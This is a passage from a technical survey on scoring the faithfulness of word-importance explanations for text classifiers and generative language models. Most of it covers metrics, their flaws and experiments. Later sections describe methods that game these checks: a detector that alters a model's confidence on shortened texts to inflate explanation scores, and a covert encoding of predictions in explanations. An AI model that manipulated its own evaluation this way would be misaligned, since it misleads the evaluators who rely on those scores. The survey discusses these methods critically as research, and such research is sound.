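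Normalising cannot change how importance measures rank on a single text, since they all share the same limits. It can change how they rank on average, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose one text has limits of 0 and 0.8 and another has limits of 0 and 0.2. LIME scores 0.60 and 0.05 on them, and the gradient method scores 0.40 and 0.20. LIME has the better raw average, 0.325 against 0.30, but the gradient method has the better normalised average, 0.75 against 0.50. The raw average suits an evaluator who cares most about large changes in confidence, while the normalised average counts every text equally. Texts whose limits almost coincide need separate treatment, because tiny differences produce large changes in their normalised scores.

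Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores except when ranking importance measures on one model. They name 11 earlier studies that compared raw scores across models and may need re-evaluation, including Hase and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and counterfactually trained models. The same concern applies to research such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, because removing attention layers can shift the limits. A change in raw scores alone would therefore not show that the explanations became more or less faithful.

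Scores can still differ widely between models after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of current importance measures less well. Another possible cause is that the limits come from masked texts. Accidental falls in confidence on these texts can raise the upper limit and make every real explanation look worse. Normalising therefore does not replace training the model to accept missing words.

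Another correction takes much less computation because it uses only the model's outputs on the full text and the fully altered text. *Tracing the Evidence* rescales each deletion curve to run from 1 to 0 between these two outputs. This removes differences in original confidence, but not differences in how many tokens a model uses. For example, both linear models already go from 1 to 0, so rescaling would leave their comprehensiveness at 0.75 and 0.90. The paper also replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so one accidental dip lowers the rest of the curve.

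### Searching for the highest score

The order that produces the upper limit is also an explanation, because it ranks the tokens. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why someone who trusts comprehensiveness and sufficiency would compute a LIME explanation instead of searching directly for the ranking that scores best on these metrics.

They used beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences with an average of 19 words.

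| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, size 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, size 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 4.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | |

Even with the smallest beam, the search beat LIME on both metrics in less than a tenth of the time. Zhou and Shah infer that one explanation could be optimal on both metrics. That may be nearly true for this classifier, but it does not hold for the OR model.

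The obvious objection is that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah checked this in several ways, and the results on other deletion tests were mixed. Beam search needed to remove 25.2% of the tokens to change a decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME, but LIME's scores correlated better with the effects of removing single tokens (0.527 against 0.438). The first test is also closely related to comprehensiveness, since it removes the same tokens in the same order.

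Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the rankings. If the search had exploited accidental model responses to particular fragments, its scores should have collapsed when the order changed. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the best or close to it. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits to the model only slightly, if at all.

A more independent check used classifiers whose important words were known. Researchers gave the texts random labels, then inserted or replaced words to indicate the new label, so an accurate classifier had to use those words. Each explanation method's score is the share of those words that it ranked at the top.

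| Change to the texts | Beam search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word added to every text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| A sentence added to every text | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| A sentence added to one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Common words replaced in every text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Beam search had a clear lead only when one class received an extra sentence. Zhou and Shah point out that this case matches the metric, because deleting the sentence turns the text into an example of the other class. In the other cases, the best-scoring ranking was a reasonable explanation but not the best one. A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 therefore means that a ranking is the best for this metric, but not necessarily the most faithful explanation.

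Any explanation method can also be used to define a metric on which it scores best. Zhou and Shah give the example of scoring explanations by their distance from a reference explanation. If LIME produces the reference, LIME gets a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey describe a less artificial case, a test of whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on a reference input. Methods designed to have this property, such as integrated gradients, pass trivially.

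*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) optimises for ten metrics at once. It collects explanations from existing methods, keeps those that score well on all ten, and trains a neural network on them. The network had the best overall scores across 12 tasks, but those scores came from the same ten metrics used to select its training data.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics if tokens can be given importance scores whose sums rank every group of tokens by its effect. No such scores exist for the OR model. Removing x₁ and x₃ has no effect, while removing x₃ and x₄ lowers the output by 0.3, so x₄ must score higher than x₁. By the same reasoning, x₃ and x₄ must each score higher than both x₁ and x₂. But removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 0.7, so their total would have to be higher than that of x₃ and x₄, which is impossible. When words are redundant,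 an evaluator therefore still has to choose between metrics.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank image regions by importance and also reports results on metrics that the network was not trained to optimize, including ROAD. These results are better evidence than scores on the training objective, although related metrics can share the same bias.

Someone can also raise the score by changing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* adds a detector for whether a text is whole, contains only the top-ranked tokens or lacks them. Whole texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. For the other two kinds of text, the modified model returns whatever confidence gives the best score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65.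 The random explanations then scored higher than LIME did on the unmodified classifier (0.38). A high score from a developer who controls both the model and the metric is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Confidence, accuracy and area

A value of 0.25 means something different for each type of score:

| Score | Meaning of 0.25 (25%) | Comparing importance measures | Comparing models | Comparing datasets |
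|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The model lost 25 points of confidence on average | Yes, on the same model and texts | No | No |
| Normalized AOPC | The ranking got a quarter of the way from the worst order to the best | Yes, on the same model and texts | Yes, with a random baseline for each model | Only with similar text lengths |
| Fall in accuracy after retraining | New models make 250 more mistakes per 1,000 texts | Yes, with the same data and type of model | Only relative to random removal | No |
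| RACU | The ranking achieved a quarter of the available area below the random curve | Yes, unless only some are signed | Yes, for types of model | Yes, if random removal leaves enough room |

All of these comparisons require the same removal method and removal levels. Comparisons based on retraining also require the same procedure, since ROAR and Recursive ROAR can give very different results for the same importance measure.

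Text length is a particular problem when comparing datasets. Suppose a model relies on just one token, and its output falls from 1 to 0 when that token is removed. If tokens are removed one at a time, a perfect explanation has a comprehensiveness of 1 at any text length. Its sufficiency is 0.05 for a text of 20 tokens but 0.005 for one of 200, because the output falls only at the last step. Edin and colleagues suspect that unused tokens in long texts are also why normalising changed the results more on short texts.

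Saifullah and colleagues remove the same percentage of a document's features at each step, so every document has the same number of steps. This makes the curves easier to average, but a long text loses more tokens per step and may lose all its evidence in the first step.

Drops in performance may also be measured in different units. Madsen and colleagues report accuracy for the bAbI stories but F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, for the other datasets. RACU avoids this problem by dividing one area by another in the same unit. Smaller steps allow higher RACU scores, so the metric is only partly independent of step size, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as independent. When they removed one token at a time instead of 10%, the results changed, but their conclusions did not.

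### What seeds and confidence intervals add

A confidence interval describes only the variation that the evaluator measured. For an audit of one deployed classifier, the relevant variation is between texts. If the fall in confidence has a standard deviation of 0.30 across 1,000 texts, an average comprehensiveness of 0.25 has a 95% interval of about ±0.02. With 66 texts, the number of short SST-2 texts in Edin and colleagues' experiments, the interval would be about ±0.07. Neither interval predicts the score after the developer retrains the classifier.

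An evaluator needs several seeds to draw conclusions about a type of model. Madsen and colleagues used five for RoBERTa, which was enough for some comparisons but not others. On SNLI, the whole interval for the RACU of integrated gradients lies above the gradient method's interval of 49.9% to 51.8%. On the diabetes records, the gradient method averages 57.9% (interval 38.1% to 72.3%) and input times gradient averages 53.4% (24.1% to 76.6%). These intervals overlap so much that the results give no good reason to prefer either method.

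One importance measure can be better than another even when their intervals overlap, because seeds or texts that are harder for both can widen both intervals. A more sensitive test is to subtract one measure's score from the other's for each seed, or for each text if there is only one model, and calculate an interval for the average difference. For raw deletion scores, the subtraction also keeps each comparison within a single model, so the same limits apply to both measures.

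## Testing the metrics themselves

Chan and colleagues scored four explanations of a classifier's decision on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first by the number of tokens they had to remove to change the decision, but last by sufficiency. The leave-one-out explanation ranked last by the first metric and first by sufficiency.

Both results can be correct, because a prediction can depend on words that are not enough to produce it on their own. But a metric can also be wrong, and researchers need explanations of known quality to detect this.

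### Telling a real explanation from a random one

Chan and colleagues measure how often a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations of the same prediction, u and v. They call this its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the metric scores u as better than v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can be sure which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they used random scores for v and took u from one of six established importance measures: LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradient and integrated gradients. For each combination of dataset (SST, IMDB or AG-News) and classifier (BERT or a convolutional network, or CNN), they drew 8,000 pairs, choosing the text and the importance measure at random each time. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

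| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Forward passes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Smallest fraction that changes the decision | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Top token changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The main reason to prefer them to monotonicity is that they need less computation. Monotonicity had the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, and with the CNN, the top three metrics are less than a point apart, which could be chance.

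The top-token test scores 8.1%, far below the 50% of a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure. If removing the top token changes the decision for 10% of real explanations and 2% of random ones, the real explanation wins 9.8% of the pairs, loses 1.8% and ties in the rest. Splitting the ties evenly would give 54%, so the test is nearly useless for judging a single explanation. Over 1,000 texts, however, removing the top token would change about 100 decisions for real explanations and 20 for random ones, a clear difference.

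Diagnosticity therefore describes how well a metric works on one explanation at a time. A comprehensiveness score that ranks the wrong explanation higher in almost a quarter of pairs is a weak basis for flagging a bad explanation in a running system, but its average over a test set can still be reliable for comparing importance measures. Diagnosticity is also an easy test to pass, because a metric can distinguish LIME from random scores without showing whether LIME or integrated gradients is more faithful.

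Chan and colleagues did not include any retraining-based metric. Their design requires a score for each explanation, and ROAR only scores a whole dataset. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences.

### Whether established methods beat random scores

Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that established importance measures are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues consider this highly likely because the measures, unlike random scores, draw on the model. They also prove that if the probability of the assumption failing for any given pair is below ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

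That probability may not be small. Madsen and colleagues found that, under Recursive ROAR, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for a BiLSTM on SNLI. If one of the six measures is no better than random for a given classifier, the random explanation is actually better in half of that measure's pairs, which make up a sixth of the total. A perfect metric would then score only about 92%. This error of up to 8 points is more than twice the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity for BERT.

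Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested the assumption on two networks with all their parameters set by hand, so the rule each one follows is known. The networks decide whether a string of letters contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with other letters allowed in between. One network counts the letters, and the other simulates a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Both give the same answer for every string.

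Hao removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until none of the four sequences remained. Removing a letter always leaves a valid string, so unfamiliar inputs cannot distort the result. The table gives the average percentage of letters removed, where lower is better.

| Importance measure | Counting network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
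| Leave-one-out | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Input times gradient | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

On the state-machine network, four of the five methods did about as well as random removal. These networks are an extreme case because Hao's construction often makes the gradients vanish, which happens less in trained models. Still, a method can beat random scores on one network but not on another that gives identical answers, because the two networks compute those answers differently.

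The leave-one-out result also shows how a deletion test can overrate an explanation. Leave-one-out scored 52.6%, fairly close to the best possible score, but Hao found that the scores it gave to letters did not match the letters that form the sequences. Blanking a letter resets the machine to its starting state, so a letter's score depends on how the network would classify the letters after it on their own.

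Another problem is that a sixth of Chan and colleagues' pairs came from leave-one-out, which the correlation test favours by construction. If the test got all of those right, its diagnosticity for BERT on pairs from the other five measures was only about 60%.

### Planting the answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, make sure they know which words matter by planting them in real data. They used three kinds of shortcut:

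- A single token, such as "#0" or "#1", determines the label.
- The same token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order, so "#0 … #1" means one class and "#1 … #0" the other.

They copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the shortcut at random positions and changed the labels to match. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. A classifier trained on the mixture had to learn the shortcut as well as the original task.

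Two checks confirmed that the classifiers trained on the mixtures had learned to use the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut and no other clue to the right answer, they reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while classifiers trained on only the original data reached 50%.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. They checked only the top token for a single planted token and the top two for a pair. The table gives precision on SST-2, where a random ranking would score about 0.05 for a single token and 0.09 for a pair.

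| Importance measure | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, and the evaluator has to reduce it to one score. Taking the list's length (the square root of the sum of squares) always gives a positive score. Averaging the numbers lets positive and negative values cancel out, which can place an influential token at either end of the ranking. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, the averaged gradient for BERT put the single planted token first in 41% to 44% of texts. Its average rank was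 between 43 and 48, however, so it must have ranked far down the list in many of the other texts.

This matters for diagnosticity because one of Chan and colleagues' six measures was the averaged gradient. If the averaged gradient behaves similarly on ordinary reviews, it is better than random scores on average but worse on many individual texts. Diagnosticity then penalizes a metric for correctly ranking the random explanation higher on those texts.

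Settings mattered as much for integrated gradients. For BERT on the ordered pair, precision was 0.71 with a reference input of mask tokens but 0.14 with one of padding tokens. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Bastings and colleagues trained and tested each classifier only once, so small differences in their tables may be noise, but the drop from 1.00 to 0.29 for input times gradient between the two models is much too large to be noise. Like Madsen and colleagues, they conclude that a method that works for one model may not work for another.

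### How far planted answers carry over

Bastings and colleagues used planted words to compare importance measures, but the same data could test a metric, which should rank the measures by precision. A simple calculation suggests that both kinds of metric would pass. In the test texts, the shortcut sets the label, and the rest of the review agrees with that label only half the time, so a retrained classifier has to guess without the shortcut. The length of the gradient finds the shortcut in 99% of texts, so removing its top token would lower accuracy to about 50%. Input times gradient finds the shortcut in 29%, so removing its top token would lower accuracy to about 86%.

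Comprehensiveness would also rank the two correctly, with scores of roughly 0.5 and 0.15. The first score couldn't be much higher, because in half the texts the original classifier would use the review's own sentiment instead and make the same prediction as before the deletion.

However, this test is easy because the planted tokens have no substitutes, so redundancy, which causes the worst errors in both kinds of metric, cannot arise. A harder version would plant two tokens that each suffice. Zhou and Shah's experiments with planted words are another reason for caution, because the ranking optimized for comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not always find the most planted words.

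A more general objection is that a classifier may treat a planted cue differently from ordinary language. "#0" is always decisive, whereas most words in a review are weak evidence that depends on context. An importance measure that is good at finding a single decisive token may be bad at ranking 20 weak ones. As a precaution, for the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone did not determine the label. They limit their conclusions to simple word-based shortcuts and note that other shortcuts might give different results.

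Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) found evidence for this objection in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained small networks to 100% accuracy on artificial languages, so that the networks had to follow the rules of each language. One language consists of correctly nested pairs of brackets. They checked whether methods that score pairs of tokens gave matching brackets the highest scores. On their scale, 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

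They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checked whether the scores linked grammatically related words. The table shows one method, which removes both tokens in a pair and records the change in the output.

| What replaces the removed tokens | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Tokens drawn together from other texts | 0.94 | 0.49 |

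The replacement that worked better on brackets did no better than chance on English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. They acknowledge that RoBERTa may rely less on these grammatical links than they expected, in which case the low score would reflect the model and not the method. Their experiment concerns pairs of tokens, so it is indirect evidence about single-token scores, but it is a good reason not to choose a method for a real classifier based on an artificial language alone.

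### The same replacement on both sides

A metric can score an importance measure higher simply because both remove words in the same way. *Double Trouble* tested this with input marginalisation, the variant of leave-one-out that averages over BERT's likely replacements for a word. Its creators had reported that it beat leave-one-out on a deletion test that also used BERT to replace the deleted words.

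*Double Trouble* repeated that test and added one that deletes the words. Both tests remove up to 20% of the tokens and measure the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT replaces the words | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Words deleted | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| e-SNLI | BERT replaces the words | **0.282** | 0.333 |
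| e-SNLI | Words deleted | 0.391 | **0.251** |

Each method scores best on the test that replaces words the same way it does. *Double Trouble* also found this effect among three versions of leave-one-out that differ only in what replaces the word. When the test deleted words on e-SNLI, the version that deletes them scored best, at 0.251, compared with 0.280 for the version that inserts padding tokens and 0.374 for the one that inserts a token for unknown words. Comparing these versions with a single deletion test would mostly show which one resembles the test. According to *Double Trouble*, comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

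The paper then compared input marginalisation with leave-one-out on metrics that do not run the original classifier on shortened texts. Under ROAR on SST-2, deleting the top 10% of tokens lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with input marginalisation. Deleting random tokens lowered it only to 89.2%, so both methods found useful words.

The difference between the two methods is much less certain. *Double Trouble* made six such comparisons, at three removal levels with and without BERT's replacements, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.037). If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one of the six would be significant about a quarter of the time. The results support the paper's main conclusion that there is no evidence that input marginalisation is better, but they do not establish that it is worse.

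Another check randomised the parameters of the classifier's last layer. The importance scores should change a lot, because they now describe a different classifier. On SST-2, 71.4% of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62.3% for input marginalisation. This lower sensitivity is a known weakness of input marginalisation. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the text hardly changes and "hot" gets a score near zero however the classifier uses it.

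More realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. A version that fills the gaps with BERT's suggestions scored slightly but consistently better on three variants of ROAR, including the one that deletes words, but its explanations did not match human-marked words any better.

### A test that deletes nothing

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, test attribution methods without removing any of the input. They give a multilingual classifier the same text in English and in translation, match the corresponding words, and correlate their importance scores. They argue that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, and a translation is an ordinary text that the model can handle.

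The ranking differs sharply from ERASER's. LIME scored best in ERASER's first results, but its average correlation here was 0.04, while one version of input times gradient reached 0.72. The models and datasets also differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The second-best result, 0.70, gives reason to doubt the test, because it belongs to a method that measures how strongly one layer of the network responds to each word and ignores the prediction. A method that always highlighted nouns would also be consistent across translations. Consistency may be necessary for faithfulness, but it is not enough. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites a similar warning from Ju and colleagues that it is risky to base a metric on the assumption that faithful explanations are alike for similar inputs. LIME's inconsistency may also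 come partly from its reliance on random samples.

### Deletion and retraining side by side

Whether retraining is worth the computation depends partly on how often it changes the ranking of importance measures, and there is little evidence on this for text. *Double Trouble* applies both kinds of metric to BERT on SST-2, but its main comparison covers only two importance measures, leave-one-out and input marginalisation. Leave-one-out scored clearly better under plain deletion, input marginalisation scored better under the deletion test with BERT's replacements, and the two differed little under ROAR. In this case, retraining mainly showed that the clear result from each deletion test was unreliable.

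Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches more systematically, but their main results for text leave out ROAR. They included it in their noise test on images and sensor data, in which a good metric ranks six versions of an explanation from least to most noisy. The table shows the correlation between each metric's ranking and that order when the evaluator removes the top-ranked features. A value of 1 means the ranking is correct, and −1 means it is reversed.

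| Data | Explanation | Deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
| PAM (movement sensors) | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler (machine sensors) | Integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

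Retraining did not reliably improve on deletion. On Tiny ImageNet with Grad-CAM, ordinary deletion ranked the explanations nearly perfectly, while ROAR ranked them largely in reverse. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to label leakage and possibly incomplete training. When the evaluator kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, all three metrics ranked the image explanations correctly.

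The test assumes that the explanation was good before the noise was added. If Grad-CAM was already poor on CIFAR-100, more noise would not necessarily have made it less faithful. The same people designed F-Fidelity and chose this test, so the result would be more convincing if others repeated it.

Existing methods would allow a direct comparison on text. A researcher could plant a shortcut, calculate the precision of four importance measures, and check whether comprehensiveness and Recursive ROAR put them in the same order. With the settings of the common job, this would take 235 training runs for each dataset and model. One dataset would not be enough, because two unrelated rankings of four measures match by chance 1 time in 24.

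### Raising the score without a better explanation

A metric can work on ordinary models and still fail once someone tries to score well on it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* showed this with the detector described earlier, which raised attention's comprehensiveness score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations.

The detector was an ordinary BERT classifier that needed only three rounds of training. For shortened texts, it also had to infer which class the explanation was for, so with two classes it had to distinguish five cases. It was right for 85% to 94% of the film reviews, depending on the importance measure. Sufficiency improved much less than comprehensiveness because the original classifier was already 86% confident on average when given only the top-ranked words.

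The paper's scores for random explanations are identical on film reviews and BoolQ, both before and after the change, so one set was probably copied by mistake. But the comprehensiveness of random explanations also rose on the three other datasets, from between 0.04 and 0.10 before the change to between 0.65 and 0.91 after it.

The paper concludes from these results that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks for researchers to compete on. The results support this conclusion well for any competition in which entrants supply both the model and the explanation.

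An ordinary classifier has no detector, and nobody designed its reactions to shortened texts to raise an explanation's score. Hase and colleagues' searches suggest that those reactions can still be erratic, but the experiment does not measure how much this distorts ordinary scores. It also does not show what a normal random baseline would have revealed, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each importance measure, including the random one. An evaluator would instead take the model built to raise attention's score and delete random words from its input. They might find that the model's confidence collapsed then too.

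Retraining would defeat this trick. ROAR uses only the explanations and the data, and the explanations did not change, so the ROAR score would be the same with or without the detector. A developer could still manipulate ROAR by changing the explanations.

The attack on EVAL-X, the separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, is less damaging than it first appears. One version looks for a single word in each review from which EVAL-X predicts the same label as the classifier. The researchers had no access to EVAL-X, so they trained four imitations and let them vote, and one word per review was enough for 84% accuracy. The paper treats this as covertly encoding the prediction in the explanation. But a word such as "awful" that leads an independent model to predict "negative" may be real evidence for that label. The attack confirms that EVAL-X cannot detect whether the classifier used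 the word, which it was not built to measure.

An outside evaluator can make the detector trick harder by not announcing the test in advance. A detector trained on deletions based on attention scores may miss deletions based on LIME, or texts in which BERT has filled the gaps with plausible words.

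## Scoring explanations of generative language models

A generative language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already generated. If the prompt is a film review with an instruction to reply "Positive" or "Negative", the probability of the one-word reply works like a classifier's confidence, and the scores for classifiers apply almost unchanged. For longer answers, an evaluator has to decide what to score and how to remove a word.

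Retraining at every removal level usually takes too much computation. A developer who only prompts a model has no task-specific training set to mask, so a strict version of ROAR would have to mask the pretraining data and repeat pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. At that scale, the 100 training runs of the common job would take 135 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on masked task data would need far less computation, but it would turn a general model into a specialised classifier.

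Deletion tests need no training, but most generative models have no mask token to replace deleted words. These models are trained to predict the next token from unbroken text, so they aren't trained to handle gaps.

### Which output to score

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that importance scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the evaluator specifies the question, including which output to explain, which number represents it, which tokens can receive importance and what stays fixed.

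Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." An evaluator could ask at least three questions about it:

| Question | Output scored | Tokens that can receive importance |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words led to "noir", given the words before it? | "noir" | The prompt |
| Which prompt words led to the translation? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt |

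Suppose the model gives each French word a probability of 0.9. Removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" to 0.05, and removing "dog" does the same to "chien". Only "black" matters for "noir", but "black" and "dog" matter equally for the whole translation, since removing either lowers its probability from 0.66 to 0.04. A ranking that puts "dog" first is therefore as good as any for the whole translation but wrong for "noir".

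Mixing up these questions can mislead a developer. If a model adds a false statement to a summary, and the importance scores for the false word fall mostly on the summary's earlier words, the developer may conclude that the source document played no part. That conclusion, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, does not follow, because the scores only show what helped to predict the next word.

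The model's own words can receive a large share of the importance. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens. The tokens it had already written received 29% of the importance and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of the conversation. When Nguyen kept the earlier answer tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, almost half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

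Reasoning makes this choice harder. If a prompt gives a train's speed as 60 km/h, the model may write "60 × 3 = 180" before answering "180". An evaluator who deletes "60" from the prompt but keeps the reasoning fixed will probably see little change, because the reasoning repeats the number. This is redundancy again, but here the model created the second copy. The evaluator has to score the reasoning and the answer together to find out whether the prompt's "60" mattered.

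The score also depends on which number represents the output. If a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at every token, its total probability is about 0.00003, so comprehensiveness cannot exceed that. Evaluators therefore tend to use the logarithm of the probability, which adds up the effects on each token. But then a single token whose probability falls from 0.9 to one in a million counts almost as much as five that fall from 0.9 to 0.05.

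To score an explanation of a whole answer, Nguyen recommends altering the prompt and measuring the probability of the original answer, because letting the model write a new answer tests something else. This also saves computation, since one forward pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer. With nine removal levels, scoring a 16-token answer as a whole takes ten passes, while scoring each token with its own ranking takes 145.

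In Nguyen's deletion test for single answer tokens, the integrated gradients ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the tokens, compared with 78% in the insertion test. These figures count wins of any size, so they do not show how much better the rankings were. They also come from one importance measure and short factual answers.

The same rankings failed another common check, completeness, which requires the importance scores to add up to the change in the model's output. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and this selection can change abruptly along the path that integrated gradients follows. Even with 200 steps, the median error was 47% of the change in output. The size of the error was only weakly correlated with the deletion and insertion results (−0.26 and −0.22), so an evaluator who relied on completeness would have rejected many useful rankings.

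### Blanking part of every token

If a model has no mask token, an evaluator can still alter the numbers that represent each token inside the model. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) does this in proportion to each token's importance. Suppose "great" has an importance of 0.8, "movie" has 0.2, and a list of 100 numbers represents each word. For soft comprehensiveness, the evaluator sets each number to zero with a probability equal to the word's importance, which removes about 80 numbers for "great" and 20 for "movie". For soft sufficiency, the evaluator keeps each number with that probability, so about 80 numbers remain for "great" and 20 for "movie".

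Both scores compare the resulting fall in confidence with the fall when every number is zero:

soft comprehensiveness = fall after blanking important tokens most / fall with everything blank

soft sufficiency = 1 − (fall after keeping important tokens most / fall with everything blank)

A rise in confidence counts as a fall of zero. Higher is better for both scores, whereas in ERASER lower sufficiency is better.

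Soft scores use the whole list of importance scores, so the evaluator need not choose removal levels. They also don't require removing whole words, which should make the altered input less unfamiliar to the model. Zhao and Aletras tested soft scores on classifiers by measuring diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric scores a real explanation higher than a random one. The table also shows the ordinary scores, normalised in the same way.

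| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AG-News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Ordinary sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft scores did better on average, but their average of 0.529 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The ordinary scores are also far below the 70% to 80% that Chan and colleagues found. This may be partly because counting every rise in confidence as zero creates ties, and ties count as failures.

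Soft scores also have a more basic flaw, which is that an explanation can score perfectly without distinguishing important words from unimportant ones. If it gives every token an importance of 1, soft comprehensiveness blanks the entire text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news article with very even importance scores, integrated gradients got 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 for soft sufficiency. Importance scores that were all close to 1 would have produced much the same result on any model, although Zhao and Aletras see the result as an advantage of considering every token.

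### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a version of the soft scores for text generation. This version keeps or blanks each token as a whole and compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after. For soft sufficiency, the chance of keeping a token equals its importance score, so an explanation that gives tokens higher importance scores keeps more of the text.

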